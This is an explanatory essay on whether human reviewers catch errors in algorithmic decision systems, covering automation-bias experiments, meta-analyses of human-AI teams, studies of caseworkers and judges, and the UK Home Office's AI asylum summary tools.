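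The developer had never heard of this man and may not have known about the ten-a-week target, but it knew the error rate and how few interpreted interviews it had tested. If it told the ministry both facts plainly, it passed on much of the responsibility, as Matthias's manufacturer does with an operating manual, but not if it advertised "94 per cent accuracy" and left out the gap in its testing. Either way, it should help find the faulty summaries and correct the tool.

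The procurement official could have asked for a trial on interpreted interviews before signing. She only needed to know that most asylum seekers use interpreters, not how the model worked. Hooper told the committee that governments can write human rights requirements into procurement contracts. This official could also have secured access to test results and a right to recover compensation. A contract can no longer protect this man, but she can suspend further licence purchases and explain why she accepted the tests.

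The minister, who had the most power over the system, knew the least about the man. Her briefing included the 6 per cent figure and an assurance that caseworkers would check the transcripts. If she had no reason to doubt the briefing, she may deserve little blame for the first few refusals. She would deserve much more if she had approved the target of ten decisions, or if she kept the tool running after someone warned her. Whether or not she is to blame, she has to explain the failure to parliament, and the ministry must answer in court for a refusal made in her name.

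There is no obvious way to express these shares of blame as percentages, and they needn't add up to a hundred. The man should not have to wait while others argue about them. The ministry should tell him that software summarised his interview, withdraw the refusal, have someone read the transcript before deciding again, and stop any removal in the meantime. It then has to search for the other people, about 59 a year on these figures, who don't know that anything went wrong.

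## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

The caseworker in the asylum example could have found the missing explanation with a five-minute search. Researchers measure how often people find such mistakes by giving them tasks with known answers and showing them a system's output, some of it wrong. A reviewer can fail by accepting a wrong output or by rejecting a right one. Laws on human review mostly address the first mistake, but in some recent experiments people made the second more often.

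### Automation bias in a flight simulator

Much of the early research on automation bias concerned aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer's help on a simulated flight task with people who had none. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, and half of them had a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students who had only their instruments outperformed those who also had the computer.

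Researchers distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a caseworker overlooks an undeclared job because the software gave the claim a low risk score. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong recommendation although other evidence contradicts it, as when a caseworker refuses an honest claimant with a high risk score even though the payslips on her desk support the claim.

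*Automation* compared performance on the same events with and without a decision aid and found that at least the omission errors came from having the aid, so the students were not simply careless. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events where it did not fail. An aid can therefore cause errors that people would not have made alone and still be worth having, if it works often enough.

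### Risk scores for defendants and borrowers

American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Ben Green and Yiling Chen tested how such scores affect people's predictions in experiments on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants read about a defendant or a loan applicant and predicted what that person would do. Some also saw the prediction of a model trained on historical data. Participants earned more for accurate predictions, so they had a reason to use the model well.

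In the pretrial experiment described in *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also raised their predictions more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white ones. The NeurIPS abstract of a talk on this research, *Unexpected Consequences of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, also mentions additional bias among participants who saw scores. A test of the model alone would have missed this bias, because it arose in how people responded to the model's scores.

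Besides predicting risk, a judge also has to decide how much risk justifies detention, such as whether a 20 per cent chance that a defendant will miss his court date is enough to lock him up. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh risk in such decisions. Their 2,140 lay participants made simulated decisions about pretrial release or government loans. In the loan task, seeing the score made people more averse to risk, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3 per cent. In the pretrial task, it made them more sensitive to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent.

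The same thing could happen in a welfare office. A caseworker who sees a fraud score on every file might come to think more about fraud and less about whether a family can pay its rent. Each of her estimates could become more accurate while her decisions became worse by the standards of the law she applies.

### Advice that matches what reviewers already think

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three survey experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants judged teachers using a prediction of their performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. If people defer to machines in particular, the first group should have followed the prediction more often. The researchers found no sign of this in the first study, with 605 participants, or in the second, with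 904.

The Dutch design compared an algorithm's advice with an expert's, whereas the flight simulator experiment compared a computer's advice with no advice. People who trust experts and algorithms equally, but too much, would show no automation bias in the Dutch design, yet they would still approve many wrong outputs.

The second Dutch study also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. This selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs, occurred to a similar degree with the algorithm and the human expert.

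Selective adherence did not appear in the third study, which tested 1,345 civil servants. The study took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants may also be more careful than the general public, or more aware of what a researcher is looking for. The evidence for selective adherence in this work therefore comes from one study of members of the public.

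There is some evidence of this among professionals, though without the element of ethnic stereotypes. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers advice from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, and the officers trusted and followed it when it agreed with their professional intuition. Selten and colleagues see some good in this, because officers who don't trust a system blindly can correct it. But officers who disregard advice they disagree with will also do so when their own intuition is biased.

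Counting only the errors that a reviewer catches can make this behaviour look better than it is. Suppose an officer is right in 70 of 100 yes-or-no cases and the software in 80, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 38 cases, and the software will be right in 24 of those. If the officer follows the software only when it agrees with her, she decides every case as she would have without it, and gets 30 wrong. She corrects 14 of the software's 20 errors, but also overrules it in 24 cases where it was right.

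### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

The largest experiment on whether professionals stop a discriminatory system comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. ("Largest" here means among the experiments on professionals in this section.)

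The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could return borrowed money or keep it. These people became the "applicants" for jobs and loans, and the researchers knew from the tasks how productive or trustworthy each had been. They then trained two kinds of model to predict this, a "generic" one that could use gender and nationality and a "fair" one that could use neither. The generic model strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

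Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, and earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well. About a third of the professionals had no AI, a third had advice from the fair model and a third from the generic one. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade, including gender for the generic model.

The professionals followed the generic model about as readily as the fair one, but they did not follow either very much. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI's recommendation.

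Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. Those given the fair model no longer did, and those given the generic model discriminated against women. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias. Human review therefore failed to stop the discrimination, although the reviewers mostly weren't deferring to the machine.

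Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when it is good. They also say that people overrode the fair model to favour the sort of applicant they preferred, but their data only partly support this. Professionals' stated preferences affected their choices about as much without AI as with either model. The experiment therefore shows that people kept their preferences when they had AI, but it doesn't show that they used the AI selectively to serve those preferences.

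The payment scheme also gave people a reason to accept discriminatory recommendations. In the researchers' tests, the generic models were correct about 91 or 92 per cent of the time and the fair ones 84.5 per cent, so gender and nationality helped to predict performance in this group of applicants. An employer who cares only about output has the same incentive. In interviews after the experiment, participants saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge company guidelines. Such a reviewer might knowingly approve a discriminatory recommendation, and better training in spotting bias would then achieve little.

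### Combinations of people and AI

A single experiment's result may be due to an odd task or an unusual group of people, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Each experiment was published between January 2020 and June 2023 and measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

To compare results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for studies with few participants. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores vary. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. A positive value here means the combination did better than whatever they compared it with.

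People with AI did much better than people without it, but somewhat worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. In 2026 the same researchers published *AutoAnalysis*, which repeats the review for generative AI, including language models such as ChatGPT. It draws on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review, and the pattern is much the same.

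| Combination compared with | 2024 review | 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The problem evidently persists with newer models, though the 2026 figures should be read with some caution. Only 171 of the results compared the combination with AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage.

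Whether the result supports human review depends on the alternative. If a law already requires a person to decide, giving that person AI seems to help on average, compared with having them decide alone. But if an agency could let the software decide alone, adding a person may make the decisions less accurate.

The 2024 review also found that it matters a great deal who is better at the task. When people alone beat the AI alone, the combination beat both, with a g of 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI, with a g of −0.54. One experiment in the review shows both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

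| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI is wrong.

This is awkward for laws on human oversight, because an agency has most reason to buy software for tasks where it outperforms the staff. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, concludes from the research that people cannot reliably provide the oversight such policies require. The averages in the reviews support his conclusion where the software is stronger, but not for the bird task, where people corrected many of the AI's errors.

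Results also varied greatly around these averages. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that nearly 98 per cent of the variation between results in the 2024 comparison with the better performer reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. A welfare agency therefore can't take the average of −0.23 as a forecast for its own office. It would have to measure how well its caseworkers and software perform separately and together.

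### When review lowers the number of errors

Review reduces errors only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce. In an invented example, a welfare agency makes 10,000 decisions a year using software that gets 8 per cent of them wrong, which is 800 errors. Caseworkers review every output and correct half of the errors, which removes 400, but they also reverse 3 per cent of the 9,200 correct outputs, which adds 276. The agency ends up with 676 errors instead of 800.

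Review has removed 124 errors, or about one for every 81 reviews. That much reviewing may be worthwhile if each error would have made a family lose its home.

If the agency then buys better software that gets only 2 per cent of decisions wrong, the same caseworkers catch 100 of its 200 errors and reverse 294 of its 9,800 correct decisions. That leaves 394 errors, almost twice as many as there would be without review.

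To find the turning point for any system, let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly reverse. For each decision, reviewers remove *e* × *c* errors on average and add (1 − *e*) × *w*. Review lowers the total only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *w*

which is the same as

*e* > *w* / (*c* + *w*).

With *c* at 50 per cent and *w* at 3 per cent, the threshold is 0.03 / 0.53, or about 5.7 per cent. If the system is wrong less often than that, these caseworkers add more errors than they remove; above that rate, they improve the results. If they reversed only 1 per cent of correct outputs, the threshold would fall to about 2 per cent. A manager who wants review to stay useful as the software improves therefore has to watch for unnecessary overrides as well as missed errors.

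The same reasoning gives some idea of what happened in the hotel and bird tasks, where the AI was wrong 27 per cent of the time. In the bird task, the final error rate was only 10 per cent, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in every 100 cases, or about 63 per cent. In the hotel task, the final error rate rose to 31 per cent, so people must have changed at least four correct answers to wrong ones in every 100 cases, and more if they caught any errors.

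This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose each error the caseworkers catch would have done three times as much harm as each one they add, perhaps because they mostly reverse wrongful refusals and add overpayments. With the better software, the 100 caught errors then count for 300 and the 294 added ones for 294, so review does slightly more good than harm. With a ratio of two, it would do more harm than good, so anyone who makes this argument should state the ratio.

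An agency can also get better results from the same reviewers by choosing which cases they review. If half of the original software's 800 errors occur in 1,000 cases that it marks as uncertain, caseworkers who review only those cases catch 200 errors and add 18. That leaves 618 errors, compared with 676 when they review everything, and takes a tenth of the work. In the other 9,000 cases, the software was wrong only about 4.4 per cent of the time, so caseworkers added more errors than they caught.

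This depends on the software being able to tell which cases are uncertain, and it does nothing for someone whose file contains a confident mistake. But it fits what people report when they try to check a language model's work. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave four groups of three people 20 minutes to check the marks that a language model had awarded to 82 exam answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer where they expected the AI to be weak. (These were design workshops and did not measure how many errors each approach caught.)

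### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer who sees a fraud score of 85 before she opens a file may read everything in it as a sign of fraud. One remedy is to have her read the file and write down her own view before she sees the score. Two recent experiments used this order, which also lets researchers see when advice changes someone's mind.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Participants made an identification, received AI advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0 per cent of trials, and cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice.

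The difference between the groups may reflect training, but cadets differ from the public in many other ways. The percentages are shares of trials, so they depend on both how often the advice was wrong and how people treated it. A system that was wrong twice as often might well have misled both groups in more trials.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested medical experts on estimating the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 assessments, advice from an AI led an expert to move an estimate across a 25 per cent threshold. The change corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in the other 38. By this count, the experts would have made nine fewer errors without the advice, although the count ignores any improvement that did not cross the threshold.

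So people who have already formed a view can still give it up for a worse one. It is harder to tell how much judging first helps, because these figures include only people who did so. They might have followed far more bad advice if they had seen it at the start. Judging first also loses most of the time the software was supposed to save, since the reviewer has to do the whole job before seeing the output.

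The medical experts gave up correct answers in about 7 per cent of assessments, with or without time pressure. Their estimates in those cases seemed to be further from the truth under time pressure, but the averages come from only 38 cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), which mainly concerns officials at work, cites earlier studies suggesting that time pressure and complicated tasks increase overreliance.

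### Explanations and warnings

Experiments give only mixed support to the common hope that reviewers will catch more errors if the system explains itself. In the 2024 review, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. Explanations also had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust.

The 2026 review is more favourable to explanations. People improved more over what they could do alone in experiments where the generative AI explained its answers, a statistically significant difference. Perhaps language models give more useful explanations than older systems, which often showed a list of weights. But Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this analysis was exploratory and does not establish a cause, since experiments with explanations may differ from the others in other ways. The analysis also measured improvement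 over people working alone, so it doesn't show that explanations help people catch the AI's errors, and a fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing.

Practice does not seem to be a reliable remedy either. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* (The Parliament Magazine), researchers report that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked and several rounds of using it. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested several ways of presenting a risk score. Some improved people's predictions, but whatever the presentation, participants could not judge how accurate the score was and did not rely on it more when it performed better.

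One reason may be that reviewers rarely find out whether they were right. The professionals in the European Commission's study complained about this. A caseworker who wrongly refuses a family may never hear from them again, so she can learn from her mistakes only if someone checks a sample of her cases and tells her the results.

The Commission's experiment also casts some doubt on whether simple warnings work. The researchers warned participants who had the generic model that it took gender and nationality into account and that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. These participants still followed it about as much as others followed the fair model. The warning may have had some effect, since there was no unwarned group using the generic model for comparison, but it clearly wasn't enough to prevent the discrimination.

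Accountability looks somewhat more promising. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites research in which people who had to answer to others for their decisions showed less automation bias. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the bias seems to vary in strength with accountability, the task and the interface. It also mentions slow, deliberate thinking and accurate expectations of a system's performance as possible remedies. Slow thinking will be the hardest of these to provide in an agency that expects each clerk to make 300 decisions a day.

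### What an experiment cannot reproduce

Most of these experiments lasted minutes or hours. A caseworker might use the same system for years, and over that time she could learn its weaknesses or stop paying attention. Experiments also tend to include many errors, because researchers need enough of them to measure how often people catch them. In an office where the software is wrong once in 200 cases, a caseworker may go a week without seeing an error, and she would probably be less alert than the participants in an experiment.

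The stakes are also lower in the experiments. Someone who misjudges a fake hotel review loses a few pence at most, while a caseworker reviewing a fraud score might have to explain herself to her manager if she overrides it, or might send a family into debt if she doesn't. It isn't clear whether higher stakes would make people more careful or more inclined to follow the system, since they could then blame it for mistakes. Also, many participants were students or online workers, although the studies of police officers, medical experts, recruiters and bankers suggest that professional experience does not remove the problem.

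A more basic difficulty is that these experiments need a right answer to judge reviewers' decisions against. The sum an applicant completed in five minutes is a fact, and so is a bird's species. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that in hiring, reviewers must protect applicants' fundamental rights as well as check the system's accuracy. EU discrimination law depends heavily on context and judges' intuitions, and a developer's statistical measure of fairness does not settle what the law requires. If lawyers disagree about whether a shortlist is discriminatory, a researcher cannot easily say whether the reviewer who approved it showed automation bias.

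Errors in asylum decisions are even harder to test for, because there is rarely any outside evidence of whether a claim is true. Researchers could give several officials the same transcript, with and without a machine's summary, and see whether the summary changed their decisions. They could also count how often the officials agreed, but agreement would not show that the decisions were correct. If five officials all refuse a man who gave two different dates for his arrest, they may share the same mistaken belief about how torture victims remember.

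## Studies of reviewers at work with deployed systems

Officials at work decide real cases, answer to real managers and often have information that the software lacks. Researchers who study them have somewhat less control than in an experiment, because they rarely know what the right decision was. The best-known American studies cover a child-protection hotline and bail hearings. The fullest recent British evidence covers asylum decisions, where the software produces summaries instead of scores.

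### A faulty score in Allegheny County

When someone phones the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. Since August 2016, these workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, which a model calculates from county records to estimate how likely the child is to end up in care. At the highest scores, an investigation is the default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

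For a time, a technical fault fed wrong values into the model, so some of the scores workers saw were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated the scores the tool should have shown and compared them with the workers' decisions. The workers changed their decisions once they had the tool, but they followed the score less often when it was wrong, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval.

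This is roughly what defenders of human review hope for, and it looks better than most of the laboratory results. One likely reason is that the workers had heard the caller's account and could look into the family's history themselves, whereas a participant in an online experiment usually has a short description and a number. The workers had also handled such calls before the tool existed.

Workers in the study were less likely to follow wrong scores, but they may still have followed many of them. A score counted as "wrong" if it differed from the one the model would have produced with the right inputs. A correctly calculated score can still be badly mistaken about a child, and the fault gave no evidence of how well workers notice such mistakes.

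Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later analysed four years of the county's decisions and interviewed the call workers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. The gap between the rates at which the county investigated Black and white children was 9 per cent, and would have been 20 per cent if the county had followed the algorithm alone. The workers said they considered a family's whole situation and adjusted for things the tool could not take into account. The findings on accuracy were more mixed, and a smaller gap does not by itself show that the county investigated the right families.

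### Judges who depart from a risk score

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) report a rare randomised trial, in a real court, of a pretrial risk score like those in Green and Chen's experiments. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, received the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a defendant's age and record, in randomly selected cases. Across 1,891 cases, the score made little overall difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. It may have led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men it rated as risky, but Imai and colleagues treat this evidence as only suggestive.

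Some of the same researchers returned to the trial in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). They found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in which judges could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode it, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

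The two results are hard to compare directly because they come from different courts with different algorithms, and because Angelova and colleagues evaluated only the overrides, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated all the decisions in the trial. A judge could make poor overrides and still be worth having if the algorithm's recommendations were bad enough elsewhere. Neither study is enough to conclude that judges are generally better or worse than algorithms.

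The large differences between judges may be the more useful finding. A court that gives every judge the same power to override will get good corrections from a few and noise from many, and the average won't show the difference. The court can't tell which judges make good corrections without measuring the results of their overrides, which is difficult.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

An official's own decision affects which mistakes can later be discovered. A court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if the judge releases him. Similarly, a county that never investigates a family may not learn whether the children are safe.

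A randomised trial can get around part of this problem. Suppose a judge decides 2,000 cases, half of them randomly assigned to come with a score, and releases 700 defendants in each half. Of those released, 110 commit another offence in the group without scores, compared with 100 in the group with them. Because assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would reoffend if released, so the score led the judge to detain about ten more of them. Since she released the same number of defendants in each group, she also detained about ten fewer who would not have reoffended. She therefore made about 20 fewer mistakes with the score, although nobody knows how any single detained person would have behaved.

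Angelova and colleagues had no such trial, so they used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If cases reach judges more or less at random, the people a lenient judge releases give some idea of how a strict judge's detainees would have behaved if released. The method depends on the judges seeing similar defendants.

The number of overrides is far easier to collect, but in a court, as in a welfare office, it doesn't show whether the overrides were right. Two judges might each reject 20 of 100 recommendations, and one might be right in 15 of those cases and the other in five.

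Officials may also override a score because the law requires them to consider more than risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia judges who saw risk scores when sentencing people for serious crimes. The judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because young people seem less blameworthy. A judge who follows that practice hasn't misread the score, even though the leniency looks like error when measured against the prediction.

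### The pilot of Britain's asylum tools

British asylum caseworkers now have two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search is a chat tool that finds and summarises official notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Neither tool rates people, unlike the visa-sorting tool that the Home Office withdrew in 2020. A caseworker still makes the decision.

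The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots that ran from May to December 2024. One pilot tested a tool that summarised transcripts. In its first phase 60 caseworkers had the tool, and in its second 45 did, with 15 working without it in each phase. Those with summaries got through a transcript 23 minutes (32 per cent) faster on average. A separate policy tool, which 50 caseworkers tried, saved 37 minutes a case.

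Technical specialists read every summary before any caseworker used it. They removed the 9 per cent they found inaccurate or incomplete, and those cases went ahead without a summary. The pilot therefore tested the tool together with expert screening. The evaluation's most reassuring result was that a sample of decisions made with summaries was of similar quality to a sample made without them. The result does not show how good decisions would be if caseworkers relied on the bad summaries, because no caseworker in the pilot had to.

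The quality checks may also have been too weak to detect a difference. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, reports on senior caseworkers' checks of the technical specialists who assess decisions. In the year to October 2025, only 38 per cent of the checks on these assessments had a satisfactory result, and the figure was lower the year before, when the summary pilot took place. If assessments of that standard found no difference between two groups of decisions, it's hard to know how far to rely on the finding.

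The evaluation also reports that 23 per cent of users, about six of the 26 caseworkers who answered the survey, were not fully confident in the summaries. About 11 of the 26 thought the summary gave them the right amount of information. None of the 11 caseworkers whom the Home Office interviewed felt that a summary had influenced their decisions, but people can rarely tell which facts they would have noticed if they had read the pages in a different order. The Home Office called the pilots small and unrepresentative and recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout.

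### Forty-five failures among 203 summaries

Every asylum caseworker had the policy tool by July 2025. The summary tool went live on 27 April 2026. Public information about their use since then comes largely from Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that campaigns to ban AI in immigration decisions. Over six months, it worked with two MPs who put written questions to ministers, and it obtained documents through freedom of information requests.

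Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026, reports that Home Office specialists checked 0.3 per cent of the summaries generated between April and July. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports that they checked 203 summaries, of which 22 per cent failed, and then examined 56 at a second stage, of which 30 failed.

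*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) traces the count to the Home Office's answer to a freedom of information request about quality checks after the rollout. Of the 203 summaries in the sample, 139 passed and 45 failed. That leaves 19 unexplained, perhaps because the specialists flagged them without failing them. If all 30 second-stage failures came from this sample, as seems likely, about 15 per cent of it failed even after a second check.

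| | Pilot, 2024 | Live use, April to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All of them, before use | 203 |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first check, about 15% after the second |
| Grounds for failing | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |

The live failure rate and the pilot's measure different things, though Open Rights Group may well be right that the live rate is significantly higher. A summary can fail the live check on only two of its five criteria, usefulness "as a case-orientation aid" and factual consistency. Illingworth points out that a summary cannot fail for a bad mark on a third criterion, relevance, which covers whether it left out the most important facts. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to withdraw a summary. A live checker might still decide that a summary with a serious gap is useless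 for orientation, but a summary can orient a caseworker quite well while omitting the one sentence on which the claim depends. The live rate of 22 per cent could therefore understate the share of summaries that the pilot's specialists would have removed.

It is also unclear how the Home Office chose the 203. If it chose them at random, the true first-stage failure rate was probably between 16 and 28 per cent. If it mostly chose difficult interviews, the rate across all summaries could be much lower.

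The 0.3 per cent figure is uncertain because the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. Open Rights Group used an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 over four months, and 203 is about 0.3 per cent of that total. If only 20,000 of those cases had a summary, the share would be 1 per cent.

A random sample of 203 gives a fair estimate of the error rate whether the total is 20,000 or 70,000. But checking so few cases leaves nearly all the bad summaries in use, which matters a great deal for the people they describe. In the pilot, a specialist checked each summary before it reached the caseworker, whereas now the caseworker has to notice any errors herself.

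Caseworkers could report faulty summaries to a dedicated inbox, which according to Illingworth received seven reports in four months. If roughly 15 per cent of summaries were faulty, caseworkers either failed to notice most of the faults or saw no point in reporting them.

Even less information is available about the policy tool. A minister said in April 2026 that specialists were still testing it, but by August his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that testing had ended, the Electronic Immigration Network reports.

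### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office's main answer is that the tools do not make decisions. In the Home Office's *Asylum* (2026), a written answer to parliament, the minister Alex Norris said caseworkers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim. He added that the department's regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered every document submitted in support of the claim. In an answer earlier that month, the Home Office said a Cabinet Office evaluation team had reviewed and agreed the methods used in the pilots. More recently, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*, the department said that trained specialists make the decisions, that it evaluates the tools regularly, and that it plans to publish updated results.

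A bad summary is much less dangerous if caseworkers read the whole transcript. Illingworth doubts that they could do so and still save the advertised 23 minutes, since that time comes from reviewing the transcript. Some of the saving may be harmless, because people read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and caseworkers in the pilot said the summary served as a refresher. But a caseworker who finishes in 49 minutes instead of 72 is probably skimming some pages she would otherwise have read, and the summary will have influenced which ones.

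*AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), says that caseworkers do not have to verify the tools' output against the original material. This is compatible with the minister's statement, because an official can read both documents, as the rule requires, without comparing them. The mandatory check would not catch a failure to compare them, since it assesses whether the official considered the evidence and does not examine the summary.

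Working conditions make careful comparison less likely. Tuckett describes the offices that received the summary tool, though he finished gathering evidence before it went live and did not study its effects. In his survey, 84 per cent of caseworkers thought that senior managers put quantity before quality. Managers raised productivity targets in July 2025, when no core decision-making unit was meeting its target for quality. Caseworkers who left typically did so after about 11 months, which gives them little time to learn what a good summary of an Afghan or Eritrean claim should contain. A caseworker who saves 23 minutes will probably have to use them on the next case.

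The tools do not seem to have made the system faster so far. Open Rights Group found, according to Electronic Immigration Network, that from April 2026 the average monthly number of initial decisions was about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29 per cent longer. Other factors, such as staffing and the mix of claims, also affect these figures, so they don't show that the tools caused the delays. Given these figures, though, time saved on one task in a pilot is weak evidence that decisions are quicker overall.

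Claimants are poorly placed to help correct errors. According to Illingworth, Turley wrote in August 2026 that the Home Office does not specifically tell claimants when it has used AI in considering their claims. They can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the summary of it. A legal opinion that the campaigning organisation Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 concluded that the Home Office's approach was probably unlawful, partly because people may be unable to correct inaccurate summaries of their own data. A court might disagree with that conclusion.

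### How a summary steers a decision that a human signs

Suppose a woman tells her interviewer that she fled because of a dispute with her uncle over land. Later in the interview, she mentions that he commands the local militia, and that when she went to the police they drove her back to his house. The summary describes only "a land dispute with a relative". The caseworker types that into the policy tool and learns that the police in the woman's country generally protect people from private disputes. The caseworker refuses the claim on the grounds that the woman could have gone to the police.

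Every step after the summary is reasonable if the summary is complete. The caseworker judged the case herself, with no recommendation to defer to, but a program had selected the facts she used. The two tools also compounded each other's effect, because the answer about private disputes was accurate but wrong for this woman's case. According to the legal opinion quoted by the Electronic Immigration Network, both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do more than index existing sources.

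Counting overrides therefore doesn't help when a program summarizes a case instead of scoring it. A caseworker who disagrees with a fraud score of 85 can overrule it, and an auditor can later find her disagreement in the records. A summary gives her nothing to overrule, and she may never discover that she would have disagreed with the program about what mattered in the case.

An omission is harder to detect than a false statement. A caseworker who doubts a date in the summary can search the transcript for it, but she can't search for something she doesn't know is missing. References from each sentence of the summary to a page of the transcript would help her check what the summary says, but they would lead her only to passages the program had selected. The pilot version did not have these references because its designers wanted to keep the tool simple.

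To find an omission, she has to start from the transcript. The surest way is to read it first, write down the facts that seem to matter, and then open the summary. She would find the police officers' role, but she would lose most of the 23 minutes. It would be faster if the software highlighted every answer in the transcript that the summary doesn't draw on, so she could read those passages and skim the rest. This would miss answers that the summary mentions but distorts. The woman herself could also read the summary in a language she understands. She is the only person who knows what she was trying to say, and she would see at once that "a relative" leaves out the militia.

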